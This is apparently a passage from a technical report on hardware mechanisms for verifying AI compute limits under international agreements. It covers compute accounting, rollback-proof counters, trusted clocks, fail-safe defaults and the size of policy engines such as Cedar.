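| Small cluster | Which chips are linked and how much data leaves | The network devices that identify chips and limit traffic |
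| Classifier | Power use or other physical signs | The sensors, the classifier and its training data |

Baker and colleagues mention that the owner could avoid some of this by moving the exempt work to ordinary processors, if that work has nothing to do with AI.

### Doing the sum outside the chip

If a device only has to record what happened, someone else can add up the computation later. Baker and colleagues call this *compute accounting*. Inspectors estimate how much computation a data centre did, check the work its owner declared, and subtract it from the estimate. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the owner cannot have done one there.

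Compute accounting gives a cheating owner a reason to make its permitted work look bigger, to cover for something else, whereas the FLOP log gives it a reason to make its training look smaller. The owner could declare the same job twice, include unused calculations that it never ran, or declare answers that it could have predicted with less compute. Inspectors could look for duplicates, ask for intermediate results and repeat random parts of the work on computers they trust. Baker and colleagues think the unused calculations would be the hardest to catch.

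Estimating how much computation the chips did is also hard, because they may run at anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of their maximum speed. One approach is to count the hours the chips were active and assume they did the declared work efficiently. Suppose 10,000 chips with a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s run for 30 days, and the owner declares 10²⁵ FLOP. If inspectors think the chips could have averaged 50% of their maximum, they can't rule out another 3 × 10²⁴ undeclared FLOP, three times the limit on a training run in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The same gap would appear if the owner was honest and the chips averaged only 39%.

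Assuming a lower speed would protect honest owners, but it would also help dishonest ones. If inspectors assumed 40% and the owner secretly achieved 50%, the owner could declare enough work to leave no gap and still hide 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from power use, but different jobs use different amounts of energy per operation. Baker and colleagues describe how an owner could exploit this. Suppose one server can do either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The owner runs each server's faster job but declares the slower one. The declared work, 100 units of each job, appears to account for both servers, but the owner has done 200 of each. To prevent this, inspectors could require owners to assign jobs to servers efficiently.

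Another option is to compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes this approach, using measurements from an Nvidia H200.

Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, relies on network traffic instead. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips and calculate hashes of it. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the traffic. Later the inspectors choose hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to computers in an isolated room. These computers repeat the work and check it against the rules.

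Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each set runs the same check, and a result leaves the room only if all the sets produce it. Both sides have to trust some simple optical parts, such as the fibre splitters that copy the traffic, but they can examine these under a microscope.

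Under this arrangement, an owner gains nothing by destroying records, because the inspectors already hold the hashes and an owner who cannot produce the matching data fails the check.

If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in n random checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 3,000 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching an owner who falsifies 0.1% of the records. But 100,000 H100s can do about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, and 0.1% of that is about three times the 10²⁴ limit. With 10,000 checks, inspectors have the same chance of catching an owner who falsifies 0.03% of the records, which amounts to just under the limit. These figures assume that every record covers the same amount of work, that inspectors recognize every false record they check, and that no traffic bypasses the taps.

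Cankaya doubts that totals are enough for a serious agreement, because inspectors can learn little from them about which models a state is running or what it uses them for. The taps are meant to provide evidence about each computation, which inspectors could check against many different rules. The design still has gaps. For example, it is unclear whether simple optical splitters would work on the fastest links, which carry data between chips during training.

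Baker and colleagues think security features built into the AI chip would ultimately give the most precise evidence. But a rival may not trust the supplier, and if someone found a flaw that software could not fix, the owners might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Owners can add separate devices to existing chips, but estimates from outside the chip have a larger margin of error. Baker and colleagues class guarantee processors as separate devices, although the most capable version would require redesigned network hardware next to the chip.

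Counting on the devices protects privacy better than Cankaya's scheme, which requires owners to keep detailed records and expose samples of them to computers that their rivals supplied. But under Cankaya's scheme, auditors can apply rules that would be difficult to write into a chip, such as Dean and Larsen's distinction between capabilities research and other work. They can also correct a mistaken definition and recalculate the total.

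A total calculated outside the chips comes too late to block the work it counts, but it can be used to decide whether the chips receive their next licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an issuer could renew licences only after auditors had received evidence of compliance. Each chip would then need to check only its licence, while the auditors handled totals and exemptions. An owner who cheated could continue until its existing licences expired.

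## Measurements of protected memory and trusted clocks

A chip that leaves the totals to auditors may still have to store a record of the licences it has used and track when the current one expires. A chip that enforces a budget or a rolling window itself must store more. Security researchers have built protected counters and clocks and measured their speed and how soon they wear out, but they tested them on general-purpose processors, not on guarantee processors attached to AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that engineers designed the existing parts to resist different attackers and would have to test them rigorously before using them to govern AI chips.

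### How a counter exposes an old copy

Many of the tests used Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). This feature of some processors runs a program in an *enclave*, a protected area that the operating system cannot read or change. An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so it must save its data on an ordinary disk. It encrypts and authenticates the data, but that doesn't prevent rollback.

The usual remedy is a *monotonic counter*, a number in protected memory that can go up but never down. Each time the enclave saves its data, it raises the counter and includes the new value in the saved copy. If the counter is at 58 after a restart and the copy contains 57, the copy is out of date and the enclave rejects it.

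Intel offered these counters, along with a trusted clock, so that offline machines could enforce rules based on counts or time. *SvTPM* (2019) describes a security module that uses one of these counters to keep track of failed password attempts. A limit on attempts is a small budget, and an attacker who could roll back the count could keep guessing.

### Speed and wear

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) reports that Intel's counters took 80 to 250 milliseconds to increment and 60 to 140 milliseconds to read. The counters' memory became unusable after 1.05 million writes. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) reports an average of 60 milliseconds per increment.

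Many computers also contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports that TPM counters can be increased about 10 times a second and wear out after 300,000 to 1.4 million writes. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) reports that the TPM's general-purpose protected memory lasts for only about 100,000 writes, each of which took 34 to 82 milliseconds when measured.

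Newer work reports similar results. *Chimera* (2026) still describes hardware counters as taking tens of milliseconds and wearing out. *CRISP* (2024) found that one type of off-the-shelf flash storage, with a built-in counter against rollback, was faster and lasted much longer than the other off-the-shelf options.

These delays are a serious problem for a database protecting thousands of transactions a second, but they hardly matter for a compute meter that saves its total once an hour, because even 250 milliseconds is only 0.007% of an hour. Wear also depends on how often the device writes. The last column of the table assumes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip.

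| Time between writes | Life at 100,000 writes | Life at 1 million writes | Work by 100,000 chips between writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 28 hours | 11.6 days | 10²⁰ FLOP |
| 1 minute | 69 days | 1.9 years | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 1 hour | 11 years | 114 years | 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 1 day | 274 years | 2,700 years | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Writing to protected memory less often makes it last longer, but a power cut can then erase more of the record. If each device keeps its running total in ordinary memory and saves it every hour, a power cut can erase the record of up to an hour of use. Across 100,000 chips, three such cuts could erase the record of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit on a training run in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The owner also controls the power supply, so the designer can't assume that power cuts will be rare or accidental.

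### Deducting use in advance

The device can solve this problem by recording work before the chip does it. Suppose a chip has used 100 hours of its budget. The device writes 101 to protected memory and then lets the chip run for an hour. If the power fails after 20 minutes, the device still reads 101 when it restarts, and the owner loses the other 40 minutes of budget.

The stored total is never lower than the true one, so only the owner loses hours in a power cut. With one cut a month, the owner would lose at most 12 hours a year, or less than 0.5% of a 2,600-hour budget. The usage allowance that resets to zero at power-on works the same way, except that the issuer makes the deduction.

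*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests two methods. In one, the device rounds its total up by a set amount whenever it starts. To avoid undercounting, that amount must cover the most work the chip could have done since the last save. In the other, a capacitor stores enough energy to copy the total from fast memory to flash as the power fails. This avoids overcounting, but a broken capacitor could leave work uncounted. A designer could prevent that by counting work before the chip does it and using the capacitor only to record how much to subtract for work left undone.

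Deducting in advance also makes one-time fuses more useful. According to the same study, fuses will probably be practical only for quantities that rise rarely and stay fairly low, such as the number of licences used. Hours of use could be such a quantity. If the device burned one fuse before each hour of work, a budget of 2,600 hours would need 2,600 fuses.

### Power cuts in the middle of a save

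A cumulative total takes only about 10 bytes, so the device can keep it in protected memory. Larger records may not fit. Parno and colleagues found that most TPMs had only 1,280 bytes of protected memory, and hourly readings for a 30-day window take about 6 kB. The device could keep the readings on an ordinary disk and protect only a version number, but each save would then require two writes, one to the disk and one to protected memory.

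*Chimera* explains why the order of the writes matters. If the device raises the counter first and loses power before saving the record, the newest record will be one version behind the counter. The device can't distinguish this from a rollback, so it can't safely continue. If it saves the record first, the owner may be able to substitute an older record with the same number.

The *Memoir* system avoids this dilemma by storing a summary of all past requests instead of a version number. It saves each new request to disk, adds it to the summary in protected memory and only then carries it out. After a crash, the program accepts only that same request again. If the request was to deduct an hour, repeating it from the previous record gives the same total, so the program recovers without deducting the hour twice.

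Parno and colleagues wrote a machine-checked proof, 5,816 steps long, that Memoir's design is safe. The proof assumes that the attacker controls the power, the disk and all unprotected software, but can't carry out sophisticated attacks on the hardware. Memoir added 76 milliseconds to each request.

A faster version writes to protected memory only twice each time the computer starts. Parno and colleagues estimate that the memory would then last over 136 years, which corresponds to about one restart a day. This version needs backup power to save its record before every shutdown. Without that save, the program will not run again. This lockout protects against a dishonest owner, but a backup power failure could also lock every chip in an honest owner's data centre at once.

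*Ariadne* adds the requirement that a power cut never leave the system permanently stuck. It changes only one bit of protected memory per save, which is the theoretical minimum. An ordinary binary counter changes four bits when it goes from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000), so a power cut partway through could leave it at any value from 0 to 15. If only one bit changes, a power cut can leave the counter only at the old value or the new one.

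Some newer systems run faster but can lose a small amount of recent data in a crash. *CVM-Store* (2026) protects the files of virtual machines in a cloud and groups changes into batches called epochs. A crash can erase one epoch of changes if the machine waits for each batch to finish, or two if it keeps working in the meantime. With hourly epochs, a compute meter that recorded work after it was done could lose the record of two hours of use, so it would have to deduct at least that much in advance.

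### Counters held by several devices

In the ROTE system, each machine stores its counter on a group of other machines and asks them for the latest value when it restarts. If up to f of them may be compromised and up to u may be unreachable at any time, the group needs

n = f + 2u + 1

machines. With f = 1 and u = 1, that makes four. Each save must reach three of them, and each restart must get answers from three. Any two sets of three share at least two machines, and at most one of those is compromised, so at least one honest machine reports the latest count.

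Saving a count this way took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network, and there was no flash counter to wear out. Over long distances it took hundreds of milliseconds or more, which would still be fast enough for a compute meter.

According to Matetic and colleagues, the only way to defeat the system is to reset every participating machine to its initial state. That would be hard if the machines had many independent owners, but a data centre usually has a single owner, who could reset them all more easily. To protect against that owner, the participating machines would have to include some held by inspectors or a rival state.

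Suppose two blocs each contribute five machines to a group of ten. The group could tolerate five compromised machines and two unreachable ones, so neither bloc could roll back a count by compromising its own five. But every save would need eight machines to respond, so either bloc could stop the other's chips by switching off its own five machines, which is the same objection that a licence raises.

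*Rollback and Forking Detection* instead spreads the memory among a service's customers. This was 96 to 2,063 times faster than using a simulated hardware counter, but it doesn't reveal a rollback immediately, as the hardware counter does. Later detection might be enough for an inspector, but it would be too late for a device that has to block the work.

| Storage | Speed and life | After a sudden power cut | Main dependency |
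|---|---|---|---|
| One-time fuses | One bit per event, never reused | Record survives | A high-voltage supply to burn the fuses |
| Flash or TPM memory | 34 to 250 ms per write; 100,000 to 1.4 million writes | Last saved value survives | The link between the memory and the processor |
| Fast memory with backup power | Little wear, because it copies to flash only at shutdown | Record survives if the backup works | The battery or capacitor |
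| Several devices together | 1 to 2 ms on a local network | Record survives if enough other devices keep running | The network and the other devices' owners |

### Clocks

Petrie and Aarne list a reliable real-time clock as a requirement for a guarantee processor. Ordinary accuracy is easy to achieve, since a quartz oscillator that drifts by 20 parts per million is off by only 52 seconds after 30 days. Stopping an owner from deliberately changing the time is much harder.

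An on-board clock with its own battery can keep running while the chip is off. Intel's trusted clock for SGX gave the time in seconds and a random number that changed whenever the clock's starting point changed. A change in the number showed that the new time could not be compared with earlier readings.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of how far digital clocks can be trusted, describes several other clocks for secure processors. It finds that any program that needs the time must run inside the protected area, which enlarges the trusted base. These clocks also lack a secure way to synchronize with an outside source.

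A cycle counter, which counts the processor's clock cycles, is quick to read but doesn't measure time while the power is off. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) points out that the counter lies outside the trusted base of current secure processors.

A clock can also be built in software. *Snort Intrusion Detection System with Intel Software Guard Extension (Intel SGX)* (2018) describes one built from an enclave program that did nothing but count, and acknowledges that the operating system could slow it down but not turn it back. This wouldn't be good enough for a licence, because a seven-day licence would last 14 days if the clock ran at half speed.

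The device can also get the time from an external server. It sends the server a random number, and the server signs that number together with the time, T. If the reply arrives d seconds after the request, the true time on arrival is between T and T + d. To enforce an expiry date, the device should assume the later time. For a permission that has not yet begun, such as one that follows a 14-day wait, it should assume the earlier time. The device still needs a local clock to measure d and to keep time between messages.

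In a data centre that can only receive data, the device can't send the random number, and the owner could delay a signed message for weeks. The message therefore proves only that the time is *at least* T. That is enough to show that a waiting period has ended, but not that a licence is still valid.

*Triad* (2023) combines several of these sources. Each machine in a group keeps time with its own cycle counter. After an interruption, it gets the time from the other machines, or from an outside server if they can't provide it. A 2025 analysis of Triad found weaknesses that could make one machine's time wrong and spread the error to others. *TriHaRd* (2025) presents a more resilient design, tested on three machines, one of them malicious.

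Sharing time is harder than sharing a count. A device that receives conflicting counts can use the highest, and at worst the owner loses some allowance. If it receives conflicting times, using the latest is safe for an expiry date but could end a waiting period too early.

A small processor can support counters and clocks. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) adds both to a small secure processor that uses the open RISC-V architecture and is meant for connected devices. Each counter stays with its program through software updates. A treaty device would also need this so that new rules didn't erase old totals. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that Nvidia's AI chips already contain 10 to 40 small RISC-V cores.

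Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that states should not rely on today's secure processors to protect a count or a clock from an owner who physically possesses the machine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* notes that the physical security of these processors was never meant for untrusted operators. *Hello Again* (2026) reports that laptops accepted outdated stored data despite having a protected counter.

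### Which limits fail safely

A limit *fails safely* if a fault makes the device stricter, and it *fails open* if the fault lets forbidden work through. The table assumes a simple device that takes an empty record to mean no past use.

| Kind of limit | Record erased | Clock runs slow | Clock runs fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous cap | No effect | Safe: a measured rate looks too high | Open: a measured rate looks too low |
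| Rolling-window cap | Open, until the lost use would have left the window | Safe: old use counts for longer | Open: old use drops out early |
| Cumulative budget | Open, permanently | No effect | No effect |
| Permission with an end date | No effect on the date | Open: it expires late | Safe: it expires early |
| Conditional exemption | Open if the device forgets that it has used a one-time approval | Open if the exemption has an end date | Open if the exemption has a start date |

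None of these faults affects a cap on the number of linked chips. If the clock stops, a rolling window becomes a cumulative budget, because old work never drops out of it.

The designer can make most of these failures safe by choosing different defaults. The chip can refuse to run without a recent trusted time, and it can apply the stricter limit unless it has current proof of an exemption. If its record is missing, it can treat the whole allowance as used. It would then stop until the parties restored the total if the limit is a budget, or it might have to wait up to 30 days if the limit covers a 30-day window.

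A token bucket would recover sooner. The device could assume the bucket was empty, and a 12-hour bucket that refills by 4.4 hours a day would be full again in less than three days. For an owner whose device has frequent faults, faster recovery might matter more than an exact window's greater flexibility.

These defaults work only if the device detects that something is missing. An older record looks complete, so a device without rollback protection would accept it. Counting down doesn't help if the device saves the remaining allowance, because an older copy would show more allowance left.

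A rule that combines an expiry date with a rolling window needs protection against both slow and fast clocks. A device that always knew the time to within a day could enforce such a rule by ending the permission up to a day early and keeping old work in the window for up to two extra days. An honest owner would lose a little computing time, but the uncertainty would never allow more work than the rule permits.

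## How large the trusted code is for existing policy languages

A trustworthy clock and a rollback-proof counter cannot enforce a limit if the program that reads them has a mistake. This program, called a *policy engine*, checks a requested action against rules written in a policy language, then allows or refuses the action. The engines discussed here control access to websites and cloud services, or limit what AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with other software) may do. A guarantee processor would have different inputs, but its designers would face the same choice between a richer language and a smaller program to inspect.

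### A language with no memory of its own

Amazon Web Services uses a policy language called Cedar in its products and has released it as open source. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action depending on who wants to do it, what it affects and any extra conditions. As Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues explain in *Cedar* (2024), the engine refuses any action that no policy permits, and a single matching "forbid" overrides every "permit". Because policies have no general loops and can't change data, the engine always reaches a decision and the order of the policies doesn't matter.

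The engine also keeps no record between decisions. The software that calls it has to supply the current time, the total used so far and any other facts that change. A budget of 2,600 hours could be a policy that permits a job if

`context.used + context.requested <= 2600`

where "context" stands for the facts supplied with the request. The parties would have to count in hours or some other large unit, because the largest whole number in Cedar is about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, far below 10²⁴.

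The drafters could instead write this limit as one policy that permits every job and another that forbids a job if the sum is above 2,600, but that version is less safe. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that the engine ignores any policy that causes an error. If the total were missing, the engine would skip the "forbid" policy and let the job run, whereas in the first version it would skip the "permit" policy and refuse the job. Cedar's validator, which checks policies in advance, rules out such errors only if every request contains the facts it is supposed to contain.

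Because of these restrictions, software can answer questions about Cedar policies that no program could answer about arbitrary programs. Cutler and colleagues translate policies into logical formulas and use a solver to check whether two sets of policies ever lead to different decisions. If they do, the solver produces an example. In one illustration, a rewritten policy that should only have stopped interns from creating to-do lists also stopped them from seeing which lists they owned. Each check took 75 milliseconds on average for their sample policies.

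Treaty negotiators could use this method to check whether an amended rule allows anything that the old one forbade. The solver would treat the total as an input and check every possible value. It could not verify that the device would supply the correct total.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, Cedar was 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, two other open-source policy languages. A typical decision takes about 10 microseconds, so a device that checked its limits once a second would spend 0.001% of its time on the checks. On a processor a thousand times slower, the share would be 1%.

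### What the proofs about Cedar cover

Cedar's developers wrote most of the engine twice. They first wrote a short model in Lean, a language for writing programs and proving theorems about them, and then a full version in Rust for customers to use. The table gives the number of lines in 2024.

| Part of Cedar | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser, which reads the text of a policy | None | None | 4,114 |
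| Evaluator and authorizer, which make the decision | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Sets and maps used by the model | 244 | 681 | None |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

The proofs show, for example, that a matching "forbid" always takes precedence and that every function eventually finishes. But they apply to the model, not the Rust version, so Disselkoen and colleagues run both on millions of random inputs every day and compare the results.

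Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing found another 21. In one case, the two versions measured text length in different units, and the developers eventually dropped the feature. Two rival states that each wrote an engine for the same treaty could easily run into similar disagreements.

Random testing also missed some bugs, including an error in how the Rust version checked whether a user belonged to a group. It would be even less useful against deliberate sabotage. If a hidden flaw responded only to one secret 64-bit number, ten million random tests would have about a one in two trillion chance of finding it.

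A guarantee processor would not need all of this code. The parties could run the validator themselves before signing a rule, so the device would need only the parser, evaluator and authorizer, which total about 9,000 lines of Rust, plus the libraries they use. If the rules arrived in a fixed numerical format instead of as text, the device could omit the parser too.

The device could run the Lean model directly. During testing, the model took 6 microseconds for a typical decision, less than the Rust version. Disselkoen and colleagues decided against running the model in their own product because few programmers know Lean and faults would be hard to trace through the C code that Lean generates. Rival states might prefer the model anyway, since they could inspect about 1,100 lines instead of 4,900, though they would then have to trust the Lean compiler.

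### A fixed table of rules

Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026) use an even more restricted language in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*. They were responding to flaws in commercial and open-source security products where the code misapplied correct policies. The firewall OPNsense, for instance, checked whether a permitted address appeared anywhere in the requested one, so an attacker could reach a forbidden page by adding a permitted address to the end of that page's address. A chip that read approval messages this loosely might accept an approval meant for a different job.

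Their engine holds up to eight rules of eight bytes each. For every request, it fills a 75-byte block with the rules, the request's details, the user's access rights and a count of the user's recent requests. Each item has a fixed place in the block, so the code only compares numbers at known positions. A rule can't contain a wildcard such as "any address that starts with X", because matching it would require more complicated code.

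The tool EverParse turns a 245-line specification into 3,966 lines of C and proves that the C code accepts exactly the blocks that meet the specification. Another 1,264 lines, written in the verification language F*, extract the fields from the request. The proof covers all possible contents of the block, so an administrator can edit a rule without a new proof. Developers must rerun the tools to add a web address, and they need new proofs to add a new kind of condition.

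A decision takes 17 nanoseconds, but the proof limits how many rules the engine can hold. With eight rules, the proof took 19 seconds and 1.3 GB of memory. With 24, it took over four minutes and almost 22 GB, and with 32, the computer ran out of memory. Iammongkol and colleagues avoided this by proving the rules in groups of eight, which took 17 minutes for 512 rules. A state could therefore repeat the proof on its own computers instead of trusting a rival's claim.

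The engine also limits how often each user can make requests. The counter resets at the end of each 60-second period, so it has the same weakness as the monthly counter described earlier. A separate component keeps the count, and the proof covers only the comparison of that count with the limit. If the component always returned zero, the proof would still be valid, but users could make unlimited requests.

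Iammongkol and colleagues write that their guarantee also depends on the proof tools, the C compiler, the hardware and a short piece of handwritten code that copies data into the block. They run the engine on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness, to keep the other components from interfering. They report that seL4 has 10,000 lines of code and about 480,000 lines of proof. Their setup also includes unverified drivers and start-up code.

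### The components that hold the totals

Cedar and the rule table both leave the counting to other software. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, show how this can go wrong even if the policy engine and the counting software both work correctly. Suppose a team has spent 9 credits out of a daily limit of 10, and two AI agents each ask to spend 1 more. If the engine checks both requests before either payment goes through, it uses a total of 9 for each check and allows both, so the team spends 11.

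In a test with 256 simultaneous transfers and a budget with room for 50, about 81 transfers went through on average when the calling software looked up the total and passed it to Cedar. Cedar's decisions were correct for the totals it received, but those totals were out of date.

A guarantee processor that handled one request at a time for one chip would avoid this problem, but it could still occur if several chips shared a budget. If 100 hours remained and 1,000 chips each asked for one hour at the same moment, they could all receive approval and exceed the budget by 900 hours.

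Peng and Wu solve the problem with a system called MasuGate. Its policy language has no loops and can't change data, but a rule can call a function such as `budget.spent(team, 24h)`, which returns the team's spending in the last 24 hours. Separate trusted code, called the provider, keeps the records and calculates the answer. MasuGate either locks the relevant total from when a rule reads it until the payment is complete, or reserves the money in advance. In the same test, exactly 50 transfers went through.

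This guarantee holds only if the provider returns correct totals, supplies its own trustworthy time and doesn't record a retried payment twice, and if no other program changes the records. The prototype uses Python and a full database system, PostgreSQL, so the trusted code is far larger than the few lines of a policy.

The separation does make rules easier to change. Peng and Wu tried five changes, such as adding a limit for each agent. With MasuGate they changed 18 lines of policy and 4 lines of trusted code. When they wrote the rules directly into the trusted code, they changed 22 lines of it. Rival states would have to read 22 lines either way, but with MasuGate 18 of them would be in the restricted language, which is easier to analyse.

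One of the five changes extended the period from 24 hours to 7 days, which required no new trusted code. But a chip that kept hourly readings for only 24 hours would need seven times as much space to store them. When the new rule took effect, it would also lack readings for the six days before those 24 hours, so it would undercount for the next six days. To avoid this, the parties would have to reserve enough memory for the longest window they might want and start recording before they needed the data.

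*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a protocol for signed tokens that AI agents pass to one another along with a task. A token can specify which tools the agent may use, how much it may spend and when its permission expires, and an agent that passes it on can only make these limits stricter. But the spending limit is a ceiling for each token, and the software that checks the token does not add up what the agent has already spent. Prakash leaves that to the system that runs the agents.

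A chip licence of this kind would not enforce a budget. An owner with a 50-hour token could run one 50-hour job after another until the token expired, or pass it to ten chips that each ran for 50 hours. AIP rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, but none of them tried to use the same budget more than once. The usage allowance in Petrie's security blocks avoids this problem.

Other designs keep the history inside the engine, including MonPoly, a monitoring program by Basin and colleagues. A related monitor, VeriMon, has a machine-checked proof that its results are correct. Such a proof can cover the arithmetic that MasuGate leaves to the provider, but it still assumes that the measurements are complete and the memory is protected.

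The table compares what each kind of limit would need. Each estimate is rough and covers only code that implements that limit with the simple methods described earlier. The estimates exclude cryptography, device drivers and the operating system.

| Kind of limit | What the language needs | Stored data | Services it relies on | Code size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous cap | A comparison | None | Meter | Tens of lines (estimate) |
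| Rolling-window cap | A comparison and a way to request the total for a period | About 6 kB for hourly readings over 30 days | Meter, clock and protected memory | Hundreds of lines (estimate) |
| Cumulative budget | A comparison and a way to request the total | About 10 bytes | Meter and protected memory | Hundreds of lines, mostly to save the total safely (estimate) |
| Time-bounded permission | A comparison of dates | None, or the highest licence number used | Clock and the issuer's signature | 1,214 lines of Rust for all of AIP, without the token library it uses (measured) |
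| Conditional exemption | "And", "or" and "not" | Any single-use approvals already spent | Whoever signs the facts | 4,877 lines of Rust for Cedar's evaluator and authorizer (measured) |

If these estimates are about right, a running total adds little code to a device that already has a 10,000-line kernel and software to check signatures. The larger burden is the protected memory, the clock and the network between chips. Banning stateful rules would do little to shorten the code that rivals must read, though it would spare them from inspecting those parts. Exemptions add more code, because a language that can combine arbitrary conditions needs thousands of lines, not counting whatever supplies the facts those conditions depend on.

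### Whether a rule language can restrict future rules

Researchers have proposed very different languages for guarantee processors. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo, describes a processor that could run any program to decide whether a computation complies. This would give the parties as much flexibility as possible without new hardware.

David Dalrymple (2025), who originated the idea of flexible hardware guarantees, said in the talk *flexHEG* that the parties should be able to change the rules about every ten minutes so that they could respond to an emergency. An update should also be able to restrict later updates irreversibly, so that chip owners could be sure no future rule would turn the device into a tool for secret surveillance. Dalrymple cited HACMS, a project that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017,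 as evidence that programmers can write software without exploitable bugs.

According to Petrie and colleagues, this would require a formal language for rules and precise definitions, in that language, of ideas such as a backdoor or "phoning home" (reporting to an authority). It would also require a bottom layer of firmware that enforced the restrictions and that nobody could ever update, so it would have to be correct from the start. They conclude that this is probably not feasible for early versions of the technology but may be possible later. Dalrymple is one of the study's four authors, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon the original vision could work.

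A language that can express any program makes the task harder. Petrie and Aarne point to Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can determine in every case what a program will do, although they are unsure how much this matters for real AI workloads. Linux faces a practical version of the problem with eBPF programs, which are small programs that users can load into its kernel after a verifier has checked that they are safe. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the verifier that let unsafe programs through.

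A restricted language like Cedar would make some of the restrictions possible. Suppose the parties promised that clusters of up to 16 chips would always be free to run. A solver could check whether each new rule would block any job on such a cluster. But if the device itself had to enforce the promise, the solver, a large and complicated program, would become part of the permanent bottom layer. The parties could run it on their own computers instead, though a later group of rule-makers might then skip the check.

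Other restrictions depend on things that no rule language describes. For example, a rule might require only that a chip get a new licence every day, without requiring any reporting. If the issuer gives licences only to owners who send in their logs, the rule still forces them to report. A solver checking the rule would not find this problem, because the issuer's condition isn't part of the rule.

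Petrie and colleagues also doubt that the people with power over the rules would agree to limit that power. They suggest that the best way to protect owners from hostile rules, at least at first, would be to use the devices only for verification, and perhaps for voluntary commitments, with no forced updates. But without forced updates, no one could impose a new limit in an emergency.

### Templates with adjustable numbers

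A compromise would be to build in a few fixed types of rule and let the parties change only the numbers. AIP already has a simple mode like this. The user chooses a list of tools, a spending limit, a maximum number of times the token can change hands and an expiry time, and the software inserts these into four standard rules. Every version of the software must produce exactly the same rules, which prevents disagreements like the one over the length of a text in Cedar.

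For a chip, one template might be "no more than B hours of full-speed work in any 30 days", with B always between 100 and 300. The device could enforce that range on future rules with two comparisons. Owners would know that the limit could never fall below 100 hours, and rivals that it could never rise above 300. A thief who stole the keys for changing B could not set it outside the range.

The ranges have to be compatible. Suppose a second template lets the parties cap a chip's speed at as little as 1% of full speed. At that speed, a chip could do the equivalent of only 7.2 hours of full-speed work in 30 days, so the promise of at least 100 hours would be worthless.

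Inspectors could find such problems fairly easily. If raising a number always makes a rule looser, or always makes it stricter, they need to examine only the setting with every number at its strictest and the setting with every number at its loosest. Any other setting allows at least as much as the first and no more than the second.

Templates also suit fast changes better than new programs do, because a rival government could review a change from 200 hours to 150 in ten minutes but could hardly review new code in that time. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a number within a set range could need fewer approvals than updating the whole system. This would fit the rule table, where new kinds of condition need a new proof but new contents do not.

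The rule table would need one adjustment first, because Iammongkol and colleagues wrote its limit on requests into the specification, and changing that number would require running the proof tools again. A treaty version could store the limit in the block as data, as the table already does with the access level each rule requires.

Many of the limits in the draft treaties would fit into templates, including training totals, cluster sizes, speeds and expiry dates. So would the emergency changes to thresholds in the draft by Scher and colleagues. But rules for tracing the computation behind AI-generated training data, or for deciding which jobs count as capabilities research, could not be set by changing numbers. For those, the parties would need either new code or a template that accepts a signed decision from an outside auditor.

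The parties would also have to decide whether the templates could change. If the templates were fixed, owners could keep a flawed one by refusing updates, as with a flawed baseline. If a broad majority could replace the templates, it could fix such flaws and add new types of rule, but it could also remove the ranges that protected owners. Templates would then make everyday changes safer without providing the permanent guarantee that Dalrymple wants. For a first system, being able to repair mistakes probably matters more than that guarantee, since the designers are unlikely to get every template right.

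## Devices in use that already enforce cumulative limits

Fixed rules with adjustable numbers already run on billions of devices. Payment cards, truck recorders and prepaid electricity meters keep a record of past use, and the people who hold them could often gain by falsifying it. IBM's mainframes apply a rolling-window limit, and in 2021 Nvidia began selling graphics cards with a conditional limit on cryptocurrency mining. Years of use have exposed problems in these systems that a proof or a laboratory test would probably have missed.

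### Payment cards

In the EU, a bank must normally confirm a customer's identity in two independent ways, for example with the card and a PIN. Article 11 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets the bank skip the PIN for a contactless payment in a shop under these conditions:

- (a) the payment is no more than €50, and
- (b) previous contactless payments since the customer last authenticated total no more than €150, or
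- (c) the customer has made no more than five contactless payments in a row since then.

Enforcing the €50 limit requires no memory. The other two limits are cumulative budgets that the customer renews by entering the PIN, and neither requires a clock.

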